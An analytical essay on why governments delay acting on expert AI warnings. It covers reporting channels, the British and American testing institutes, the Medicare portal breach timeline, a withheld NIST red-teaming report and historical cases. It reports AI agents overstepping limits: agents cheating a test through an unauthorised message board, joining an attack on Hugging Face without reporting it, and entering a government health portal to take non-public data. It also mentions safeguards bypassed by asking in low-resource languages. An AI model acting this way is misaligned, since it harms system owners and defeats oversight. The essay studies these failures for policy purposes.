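# Why expert warnings about AI stall in government, and who answers for the delay

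## What counts as a warning, a recommendation and a deferral

Expert warnings about artificial intelligence are messages in which scientists, government testers, auditors or companies tell a government that AI systems may cause harm or are already causing it. Governments ask for many of these warnings. In November 2023, ministers from 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The British and American governments each announced an institute to test such models. Experts have since given governments measurements, forecasts and proposals for action. Governments have adopted some of the proposals, rejected others, and neither acted on nor rejected the rest.

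Governments were slow to act on expert warnings long before AI, and researchers have studied these delays. Deciding who is responsible for a particular delay requires clear terms, because people use "warning" for anything from a technical memo to an explosion.

### Warnings, findings and recommendations

A warning is a message to a government that a harm is possible or under way, with reasons to believe it. A forecast that came with reasons still counts as a warning if it turns out to be wrong. An accident becomes a warning only when someone tells the government about it.

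The incidents of summer 2026 show why the difference matters. They involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human input. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that between 7 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity test inside the AI company OpenAI, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test and says the agents' actions were unintended.

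OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*), but for a while nobody reported it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that only a handful of the agents considered alerting the company and none did. OpenAI's technical report traces the agents' unplanned messaging back to May, so there was something to report about two months before the public heard of it. The company had disclosed the break-in by 22 July, the date of ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). On 7 September, Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament about it, along with incidents that the AI company Anthropic and the UK's own testing institute had reported (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

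A finding is a statement of what the experts concluded is true. Narayan, the minister, cited a finding from the UK institute's tests that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could handle dependably had been doubling every five months since late 2024. The minister's statement also contained a warning that public safety and national security could be at significant risk if capabilities advance faster than the techniques for controlling them. A recommendation is a statement of what the experts think a named body should do, so neither of these is one. The institute would have made a recommendation if it had added that ministers should make developers report incidents within ten days.

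Many expert documents deliberately present findings without recommending policy. The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by many governments, is one example. A government can believe or dispute a finding, but it has no proposal to accept or reject until somebody works out what should be done in response. If nobody has that job, a finding can be public, correct and widely read without leading to any action.

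### Deferral, rejection and non-receipt

Officials defer a recommendation when they put off deciding on it, or when they accept it but put off acting on it. The second kind of deferral is harder to spot because the public record shows an acceptance.

A rejection is a decision that somebody made, usually for reasons that critics can attack. A deferral gives critics much less to attack. Non-receipt means that the message never reached anyone with the authority to act, and any fault lies with the people and procedures that should have delivered it.

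A refusal, a deferral and an oversight can look the same from outside. Suppose a committee sends a department a recommendation in March and nothing has happened by December. The minister may have refused it in a private meeting, the department may be waiting for a budget round to finish, or a junior official may have left it alone, thinking it was another team's responsibility. Only internal records can show which of these happened.

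Deferral can be reasonable. An official who waits six weeks for a test result that could change the decision is probably doing the job well. To judge a deferral, it helps to ask whether the official set a date or condition for deciding, and whether anyone was responsible for returning to the matter once that date arrived or the condition was met.

### How expert advice arrives, and who has to answer

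Whether anyone must reply to an expert's advice depends mostly on how it reached government. The rules below are the general British and American ones.

| Channel | Who answers | Deadline for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned report | The body that ordered it, if it chooses to | None, unless the law or contract behind the report sets one |
| Standing advisory committee | UK: the minister. US: the President, for presidential committees | UK: none in general, though ministers must answer the Climate Change Committee's yearly progress report by 15 October. US: one year |
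| Auditor | US: the head of the agency. UK: the government, once Parliament's Public Accounts Committee takes up the audit | US: 180 days. UK: normally two months |
| Parliamentary committee | UK: the department concerned. US: nobody, as a general rule | UK: two months, by convention |
| Public inquiry | UK: the minister who set it up, by custom | None in the Inquiries Act 2005 |
| Government testing institute | Ministers or agency heads, at their discretion | None in general law |
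| Disclosure by a company | The agency that receives it, at its discretion | Usually none; the deadline falls on the company |

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the President to tell Congress what he proposes to do about a presidential committee's public report, or why he proposes to do nothing. This requirement does not cover committees that advise a single agency. Under British principles on scientific advice, ministers should publicly explain a decision that goes against the advice, but there is no general timetable for doing so.

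Audit recommendations have the firmest rules. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, makes a recommendation to an agency, federal law requires the agency's head to report to Congress in writing on the action taken.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state but set no deadline for the state to act on the report.

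The duty to respond, a rule that the recipient must answer publicly by a deadline, is strongest for audits, which mostly look back at existing programmes. It is weakest for test results and incident reports, which provide much of the newest evidence on AI. Even the firm rules require only an answer by a deadline, which may or may not lead to action.

### The British and American testing institutes

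The UK founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Narayan calls it the first body of its kind in the world and says its purpose is to study what the most advanced systems can do, work with developers to make those systems safer before release, and ground policy in independent evidence. AISI tests models but does not regulate them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but note that it has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. It therefore has some reason to be careful about how strongly it criticises them.

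It is also unclear which department should answer for AISI's findings. AISI's website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the Cabinet Office issued Narayan's statement and, in September, announced a new vice-chair for the institute (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI can also bypass both departments. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to the Prime Minister on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

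The Commerce Department set up the American unit as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably follows from an order of 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes that order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" across the government's vocabulary.

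NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, an administration can reshape the centre largely as it likes.

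The present centre, CAISSI, has begun to go silent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three of its senior officials would move to the White House, where an official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, the centre's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST is still taking comments, until 22 February 2027, on the centre's draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

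The move has some merit, because findings would start out closer to the President's advisers and could reach them more easily. The worry about independence is that political staff would see the findings first and could decide how widely to share them.

### What the official answers commit a government to

Official replies come in a small number of forms, and the wording matters more than it appears to.

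"Accepted" commits the government to doing what the recommendation asks. The value of that commitment depends on whether the reply sets a date and names somebody to do the work. British government replies to the Public Accounts Committee normally include a target date, so the committee can later check whether it was met.

"Accepted in principle" is much weaker than "accepted". The government agrees with the aim but stays free to choose the method, funding and timing, so it can do nothing for years without contradicting itself. Sometimes the response is sincere, because the experts have identified a real problem but proposed a clumsy remedy. It is more likely to be sincere if it says what the government would do instead.

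"Noted" commits the government to nothing. It does prove that the message arrived, which can become important years later.

The plainest form of deferral is for a government to say that a recommendation is "under review". It has then promised a decision, but without a date the promise is hard to break, because the review can always continue. Narayan used similar language in September. The minister said the government "will consider whether" to clarify or strengthen protections for increasingly autonomous AI systems, through any of three cybersecurity instruments, but gave no date. Strictly, this was not a deferral, because the minister was not answering a recommendation. In the same statement, the minister committed £115 million to two new programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents, which Parliament can follow up.

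"Rejected" closes the matter for now. It is often the most useful reply an expert can get short of acceptance, because the reasons given show what evidence might change the answer.

No reply is the hardest to interpret. It may mean deferral, a refusal nobody wanted to announce, or a message that never got through.

American agencies use slightly different terms when they respond to GAO recommendations, saying that they concur, partially concur or do not concur. GAO then keeps its own record of whether the agency has carried out each recommendation, and does not treat agreement as proof that it has. Few other channels have a similar record.

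### The gap between warning and response

Scholars of war prevention studied this problem well before anyone applied it to AI. Governments and charities had invested in forecasting where violence would break out, expecting better forecasts to bring earlier action. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, George and Holl (1997) accepted that preventive action needs early warning. They argued that warning was not enough, however. In their account, leaders may doubt an ambiguous forecast, and a clearer one helps with that. But clarity does little when leaders resist a forecast because believing it would force them into an expensive or unpopular choice.

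In *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (2010), Christoph Meyer and colleagues revisited the debate and treated warning as an attempt at persuasion. This puts some of the burden on the sender, because an accurate warning can still fail if the recipient has no reason to trust the sender or if the sender does not say what to do.

In *Predictable surprises* (2004), the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins examine a similar problem in organisations. They use the title phrase for disasters that catch unprepared leaders who already had the information needed to foresee them. Their main examples, according to American City & County's *Predicting the predictable surprise*, are the September 11 attacks and the collapse of the energy company Enron.

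Istari's *Predictable surprises* sorts the barriers to prevention into psychological, organisational and political ones. People discount harms that are distant or that they have never experienced. Organisations scatter information across offices, so nobody has all of it. Groups that profit from the present arrangement lobby to keep it. Leaders must also spend now on prevention for a benefit that comes later, possibly under a successor, and that is invisible if the policy works.

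Bazerman and Watkins also suggest judging leaders afterwards by whether they recognised the threat, gave it the right priority and mobilised people to deal with it. This is fairer than asking only whether they knew, because an official may have recognised a danger and reasonably ranked it below others.

The weakness of this literature is its choice of cases. MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* gives a typical list, including the Iraq War, Enron, the subprime mortgage crisis and the government response to Hurricane Katrina. The list has no warnings that officials heeded in time and none that turned out to be mistaken, though such cases exist. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

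Looking only at warnings that preceded disasters can greatly exaggerate how often officials fail to act. As an invented example, suppose an office receives 1,000 warnings in a year, of which 20 describe harms that will happen unless somebody acts. Officials act in time on 15 of the 20 and put off the other five, and five disasters follow. An investigator who starts from the disasters will find five sound warnings and five failures to act, a failure rate of 100 per cent, although the true rate for sound warnings was 25 per cent. The investigator will also miss the other 980 warnings, which looked much the same on arrival and would have used up money and attention for nothing.

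The bias does not excuse anyone. Each of the five deferrals may have been negligent, and the files may prove it. But a collection of disasters cannot show how often governments ignore good advice, or whether a rule that made them act on these five warnings would also have made them act on several hundred false alarms. Many warnings about AI also concern harms that have not happened and may not, so nobody can yet say whether those warnings are good advice or false alarms.

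A sounder method is to collect every warning that arrived in a given period, before anyone knows how it turned out, and follow each one to its outcome. GAO's records come close, because they include the recommendations that agencies carried out as well as those they did not. But they cover only GAO's own recommendations, so they would not include an AI company's incident report or an institute's test result.

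## How a warning reaches the people who can act

To trace a warning from the day it arrives, a researcher has to know who opened it, when, and whom they told. Governments rarely publish that information. The Australian government did in November 2026, when a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an OpenAI agent that had entered a government health website.

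A warning normally goes through five steps before anyone can decide what to do about it. It arrives at some address. Staff triage it with a first sorting by urgency and credibility. Specialists validate it by checking whether the claim is true. Somebody then escalates it to people with more authority, and officials brief a minister.

### The Medicare portal incident

Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from the tabled documents. Early on Friday 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered the agency's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian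 Institute of Health and Welfare.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access occurred on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The two dates probably refer to the same moment, since it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the agent entered |
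|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has an internal record of the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public tip-off address at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email and begin triage | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin validation | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
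| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and three other bodies learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government publishes terms of reference for a review | 97 |

Of the 92 days before the Prime Minister's office heard, 83 belong to OpenAI and nine to the government.

### OpenAI's 83 days

For up to 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done. After the Hugging Face attack in July, the company reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August. The fault in this first period was in OpenAI's monitoring rather than its reporting.

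The next 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI had a written record and had not told the website's owner. Some checking was reasonable, and the company may have been sorting through other incidents from the same search. But 29 days is nearly twice the 15 days that California's frontier AI law gives developers to report a critical safety incident, though this incident may or may not have met the law's definition. The delay could also have been longer, since the record existed by 12 August at the latest.

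Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026) and objected to its use of a public inbox (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026). OpenAI has offered little defence. In *How we will do better for Australia*, dated 28 September 2026, it apologised for both the access and its handling of the response. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes this as an admission that the company had bungled the matter. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

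### The government's nine days

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am on a Thursday, to an address where Services Australia takes cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The address determined who would read the email first and what they would expect it to be. People mostly use such inboxes to report website flaws, and OpenAI described its message as being about a "security vulnerability". OpenAI also said that one of its own models had found and used the flaw, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but a hurried reader could still have taken the email for an ordinary flaw report.

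The agency's cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. A sweep at about the same time each day would have picked it up within 24 hours, so Thursday's sweep probably missed it or did not take place.

Triage began on Friday afternoon and validation on Monday 14 September. Services Australia's cybersecurity operations centre works around the clock, and its analysts took up the case on Monday night. They could presumably have started on Friday if the team had rated the email as urgent. The gap suggests that the team judged that it could wait until Monday, which is normal for a report of a flaw with no sign of stolen personal data.

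Validation was quick, and by Tuesday the team had confirmed that the vulnerability was real. Agency staff were already repairing and strengthening the system on Monday, before the confirmation. The agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, had also given other technology executives what the documents call "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability.

On Monday the agency passed on the report before confirming it, but to other technology executives within the agency. According to Information Age, the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. That was about four days after the agency had confirmed the vulnerability. The delay mattered most for the Coordinator, whose job is to bring agencies together during a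 cyber incident.

An official can escalate a report before confirming it and state how sure they are of it. Checking still matters, because anyone can write to a public inbox and claim to be OpenAI, and if an agency forwards every alarming email, people will soon stop opening its messages. But with almost no effort, an official could have sent a two-line note on Friday to report that someone claiming to be from OpenAI had described a break-in by one of the company's models, and that staff were checking.

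The government moved faster once the news reached Albanese's office. By 24 September, about five days later, he was criticising OpenAI in public and his department had published the scope of a review. The messages from those days show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. That concern is common at the briefing stage, when a minister's advisers have to decide what to do and what to say at the same time.

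For the Prime Minister's office, then, the nine days are a case of non-receipt and not of deferral.

The delay probably did little practical harm. The agent had entered and left the agency's systems nearly three months earlier, OpenAI had found no sign that it kept any access, and repairs began on the second working day that the agency had the email. The main loss was to the rest of the government. The agent had already tried to get into one other public body, and a coordinator who knew on 11 September could have asked more agencies to check their systems and pressed OpenAI for details a week sooner.

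### What the Rapid Review found about escalation

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review. It worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* included "escalation pathways" in the review's scope, along with reporting duties and the adequacy of existing law.

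PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* concludes that the government's incident management procedures are well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity, but were not designed to identify or respond to a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether, or to what extent, the incident was new. As a result, nobody across government considered its wider consequences for policy and regulation early on.

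A procedure for malicious attacks makes staff ask whether there is a hostile actor, whether anyone has stolen personal data, whether a service is down, and whether the intruder still has access. Scales for rating cyber incidents generally use similar questions. Based on what OpenAI reported, the Medicare incident would have scored low on all of them, which would have made it seem less worth escalating. Different questions would have given staff reasons to escalate it. A company had lost track of one of its own systems for weeks, the system had entered a government website without instructions to do so, and nobody in government knew how many other websites it had visited.

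PM&C similarly says the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. It wants technical agencies to share information faster with the Coordinator and other parts of government, so decision makers can respond to incidents of significant public interest. The government accepted all 18 of the Review's recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

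The finding about novelty is a persuasive account of the procedures but a weaker excuse for the people using them. When OpenAI's email arrived, the Hugging Face attack had been public for seven weeks, and Narayan had told the British Parliament about it three days earlier. PM&C writes that incidents of this nature "were warnings months ago". By September, an agent breaking into computers without being told to was a known type of event, but nobody had added it to the list of things Australian agencies should escalate.

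There is also some reason to doubt that the procedures worked well for ordinary attacks. Australia's national auditor, ANAO, had examined how Services Australia handled cyber incidents, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) says the auditor rated the agency's arrangements only "partly effective" and found it poorly placed to keep services going or restore them after a major breach. The two assessments can both be right, because the agency had two years to improve and PM&C was judging the whole government's procedures. ANAO also recorded that 82 per cent of the central government bodies covered by one survey said they had an incident response plan, but a plan that works for some incidents may not cover the one that occurs.

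Services Australia also helped to review its own conduct, which is a reason to read the praise carefully. But the Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute took part too, and because both had learned of the incident late, they had good reason to say that the agency should have told them sooner.

### Signals and noise

The American historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote the best-known study of missed warnings, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She asked why Japan's attack on the US Pacific Fleet in December 1941 succeeded even though American codebreakers had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages for months. She distinguished signals, which are pieces of evidence that point to a particular danger, from noise, which is all the other evidence that is irrelevant or points somewhere else.

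Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of signals but had trouble recognizing them among a far larger number of messages suggesting attacks on other places, or no attack at all. After the attack, anyone could pick out the right signals because they knew what to look for.

A warning can get through and still fail if the person who receives it misinterprets it. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, two army radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching and reported it. The officer who took the call knew that American bombers were due from California, wrongly assumed that these were the bombers, and told the operators not to worry.

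Something like this probably happened at Services Australia, where staff had a correct report and could readily classify it as a website flaw. The comparison is limited because Japan was hiding its plans, whereas OpenAI gave its name, described what had happened and offered evidence. Noise in the inbox may explain the first day and a half of the delay, but it cannot explain the days after 15 September, when staff had found the message, read it and confirmed the vulnerability.

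### The arithmetic of triage

Noise also limits what any screening process can do. Suppose an office receives 1,000 messages, of which five are serious. Its staff screen them quickly and flag some for a proper look. Their screening is fairly good, flagging 80 per cent of the serious messages and only 5 per cent of the rest.

Staff will flag four of the five serious messages. They will also flag 5 per cent of the other 995, which is about 50. The share of flagged messages that are serious is therefore

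4 ÷ (4 + 49.75) = 0.074, or about 7 per cent.

An official who opens the flagged messages will find that about 13 in 14 are harmless, even though the screening classifies most messages correctly. Harmless messages outnumber serious ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many more false alarms than correct flags. Statisticians call this the base rate problem.

The office also misses one serious message. Suppose its managers respond by lowering the threshold for flagging, so that staff catch all five serious messages but now also flag 20 per cent of the rest. Assume that each flagged message takes four hours to review properly and that the office can review 15 a day.

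| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious messages flagged | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Other messages flagged | about 50 | 199 |
| Share of flagged messages that are serious | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| Staff time for proper checks | about 215 hours | about 815 hours |
| Working days to clear the pile | about 4 | about 14 |

The fifth serious message takes about 600 extra hours, or some 16 weeks of one person's work. That time may be well spent, and it clearly is if the message is about a failing dam.

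The last row shows the drawback of the lower threshold. If staff take the flagged messages in no particular order, a serious one waits about two days on average under the original threshold and about seven under the lower one. Unless the office also hires more people, catching the fifth message makes the other four wait longer. An order to treat every warning as urgent has the same effect, because staff then can't decide which to open first.

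A lower threshold may still miss a warning about something new. The 80 per cent success rate is an average over all serious messages. If four of the five describe familiar attacks and the fifth describes a new kind, staff who recognise every familiar attack but never the new kind will also score 80 per cent. Telling them to be less strict about the familiar signs would bring in more false alarms about familiar attacks. They would need to know what else to look for, and PM&C found that this was missing from the Australian procedures.

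### Failures that no procedure can prevent

Reformers tend to respond to an intelligence failure by reorganising offices or adding procedures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that such changes can reduce failures but cannot end them, because the evidence about a future threat is usually ambiguous and every remedy causes trouble elsewhere. If analysts warn more often, they raise more false alarms, and leaders learn to discount their warnings. Appointing somebody to argue against the prevailing view helps until colleagues start to treat the objections as a ritual. Betts also thought that leaders who receive information with their minds already made up make the worst mistakes more often than the people who collect it.

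Israel's experience in 1973 shows how a false alarm can weaken the next warning. In May its army carried out a costly partial mobilisation because it feared an attack by Egypt and Syria. The head of military intelligence had thought an attack unlikely, and none came. When Egyptian and Syrian troops massed again in the autumn, he again judged war unlikely, and he had more credibility because he had been right in the spring. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

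Betts's argument is easy to abuse, since an official can call any failure inevitable. It applies to failures as a class, and an office can use it to excuse a particular failure only if the evidence was ambiguous when it arrived. An anonymous warning that some future model may become dangerous can be ambiguous, but OpenAI's email was not, because it concerned a past event, named the website and came from the company responsible, and staff could test its main technical claim in two working days.

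A separate address for AI developers reporting on their own systems, with a named official on call, would do more for this kind of warning than extra vigilance in a public inbox, and it would not require lowering the threshold. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 messages come from such developers, and that two of those 20 are serious. The same screening, applied to this group alone, would on average flag 1.6 serious messages and 0.9 harmless ones, so 64 per cent of the flagged messages would be serious. In practice, 20 messages would not need screening, because one person could read each of them on the day it came in.

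Such an address would stay useful only if it received few messages. In many countries, banks face penalties for failing to report suspicious payments, so some report almost anything that might later look bad, and investigators receive far more reports than they can read. AI companies facing similar penalties could do the same. A government can limit this by stating which events a developer must report at once and which can go into a monthly summary, though someone then has to revise the list whenever an AI agent does something not on it.

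## Findings that are withheld, restricted or edited before release

Officials who have received a warning also decide who else may see it. They can withhold a finding, restrict it to a few readers, or change it before publication. Any of these can delay action, even unintentionally, because much of the pressure on a government to respond comes from outside the office that holds the finding. Legislators ask questions, journalists compare what ministers said with what the experts wrote, and companies check whether their own products have the same fault. They cannot do any of this with a document they have not seen, and they are unlikely to request it under freedom of information law if they don't know it exists.

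Some duties to respond also depend on publication. The US President must respond to a presidential advisory committee's report within one year, but only if the report is public. President Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026. If that report stays private, the deadline will not apply.

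### The early months of BSE

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Britain's handling of it is a useful comparison because a public inquiry later examined the government's files.

Scientists at the government's Central Veterinary Laboratory recognised the disease in November 1986. The next month the laboratory's head of pathology, Raymond Bradley, sent his superiors a note that he marked confidential. He warned that if the disease proved to be a cattle form of scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, it could severely affect exports and might have consequences for people too. Ministers heard about the disease in June 1987, and the first scientific description appeared in a veterinary journal at the end of October, almost a year after the discovery.

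The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the State Veterinary Service had embargoed information about the disease in the first half of 1987. The embargo impeded the collection of data on how far BSE had spread, and the inquiry concluded that it should not have happened. The government needed farmers and private vets to report sick cows, but few of them would report a disease they had never heard of.

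The damage the embargo did is harder to estimate. Cattle usually fall ill about five years after infection, so by 1987 many were already infected and no announcement could have saved them. By the end of that year a government epidemiologist had traced the disease to feed made from animal remains, but ministers did not ban such feed for cattle until July 1988. The embargo had ended by then, so it cannot directly explain the last months of delay. But if better data had led to an earlier ban, fewer animals would have caught the disease and fewer infected ones would have entered the food supply. In March 1996 the government announced a probable link between BSE and a new human brain disease, which has killed 178 people in the UK.

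Bradley had one good reason for caution, since nobody was yet sure of the diagnosis. The worry about exports was a much worse reason for keeping vets uninformed. An outsider in 1987 could not have known which reason mattered more to the officials. Phillips also concluded that the government had not lied to the public about the danger to people. Officials had believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist over-reaction.

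### NIST's unpublished red-teaming report

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days red-teaming AI systems, which means attacking them to find weaknesses before somebody else does. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, as part of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

The targets included Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, a Synthesia tool that generates video avatars, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on a WIRED article. Company representatives were present. The testers worked from AI 600-1, NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI, and tried to make the systems do things the guide lists as dangers, such as spreading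 disinformation or leaking private data.

Testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups if the tester asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Testers got other systems to reveal personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. They also reported that NIST had defined some of the guide's categories too vaguely for a tester to use.

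The team finished a report, but NIST never published it. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication*, a post on a Williams College website, adding "it was January 2025… draw your own conclusions". Donald Trump took office that month. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One anonymous participant suspected that the reason was opposition to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had turned its attention to AI that could help build weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

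These explanations all come from unnamed people, and none points to an order from the new administration. Officials who expect trouble from their next bosses can hold a report back without being asked, and may leave no record of a decision. The problem also seems to predate the new administration. A former NIST employee said that even under President Biden it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco.

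The lack of a published report probably hurt outsiders most, because the participating companies could learn of the flaws in their own products without one. Had the report been published, another developer might have checked whether its own model's safeguards also weakened in Gujarati. Organisations using AI 600-1 did not learn that testers had found parts of it unusable. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for similar red-teaming, and the people who would have to organise it could not consult the earlier results.

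The findings were also losing value. WIRED published its article in August 2025, ten months after the exercise. Narayan had told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could handle was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would have quadrupled by the time the article appeared, and a report about models from October 2024 would have described systems well behind the newest ones.

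In November 2025, NIST published a report from its ARIA programme, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). It describes a pilot called ARIA 0.1, which is a different exercise from the one in the missing report, though the two reports are easy to confuse because both involve red-teaming.

| | October 2024 exercise | ARIA 0.1 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Products including Llama, Anote, Synthesia's avatar tool and Robust Intelligence's security product | Seven applications from five organisations |
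| Testing | Two days of red-teaming by about 40 researchers | Model testing, red-teaming and field testing |
| Tasks | Getting past safeguards, using the risks in AI 600-1 | Three scenarios, named TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder |
| Report | Finished but unpublished | Published in November 2025 |

The pilot report mainly covers how NIST designed the tests and assessed the results. Its publication shows that the new administration had not suppressed the whole programme, but the report does not include the 139 findings.

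### The American testing centre in 2026

The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, reportedly stopped issuing public reports on AI models in June 2026. By August, members of Congress had started asking why, according to ABC News. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Political control is one possible reason the centre's public reports appear to have stopped. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that somebody there could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. But the public reports appear to have stopped months before the new arrangement began, which weakens this explanation, although political staff could have influenced the centre earlier.

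The centre may also be too weak to publish much. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The department hired and fired a director within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. A small unit that keeps losing people can stop publishing because nobody has time to finish a report or the authority to approve it. Supporters of the move towards the White House say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If so, the move could make the centre stronger but also make the first problem worse.

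At least one of the American centre's results has still reached the public, through Britain's AI Security Institute. In the summer the institute posted on its website a preliminary assessment, made jointly with the centre, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The two bodies found that the model trailed the leading closed American models, a result that an American administration had little reason to hide.

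NIST and its partners have continued to publish advice, including voluntary practices that NIST and two security agencies issued in October for handling incidents while developers train AI systems (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Such guidance can help a company prepare for an accident, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous, so legislators deciding whether to regulate need the test results more.

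The US government may soon receive more information about AI failures. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers in October that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches and hacks to federal officials. This could prevent a repeat of the months of silence before Australia learned about its Medicare portal. But the officials who receive a report will decide whether anyone outside the government hears about it.

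The White House has also held back a voluntary framework of its own for testing frontier AI models. It finalised the framework in August and had still not released it on 10 September, when CBS News reported the delay. Withholding the framework makes its rules hard to enforce, though it hides no danger directly, since the document contains rules rather than findings. Companies are not legally bound by a voluntary framework, so enforcement usually depends on public criticism of those that ignore it, and critics cannot identify them without knowing what companies have agreed to. Later in September, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

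### The Australian committee's letter

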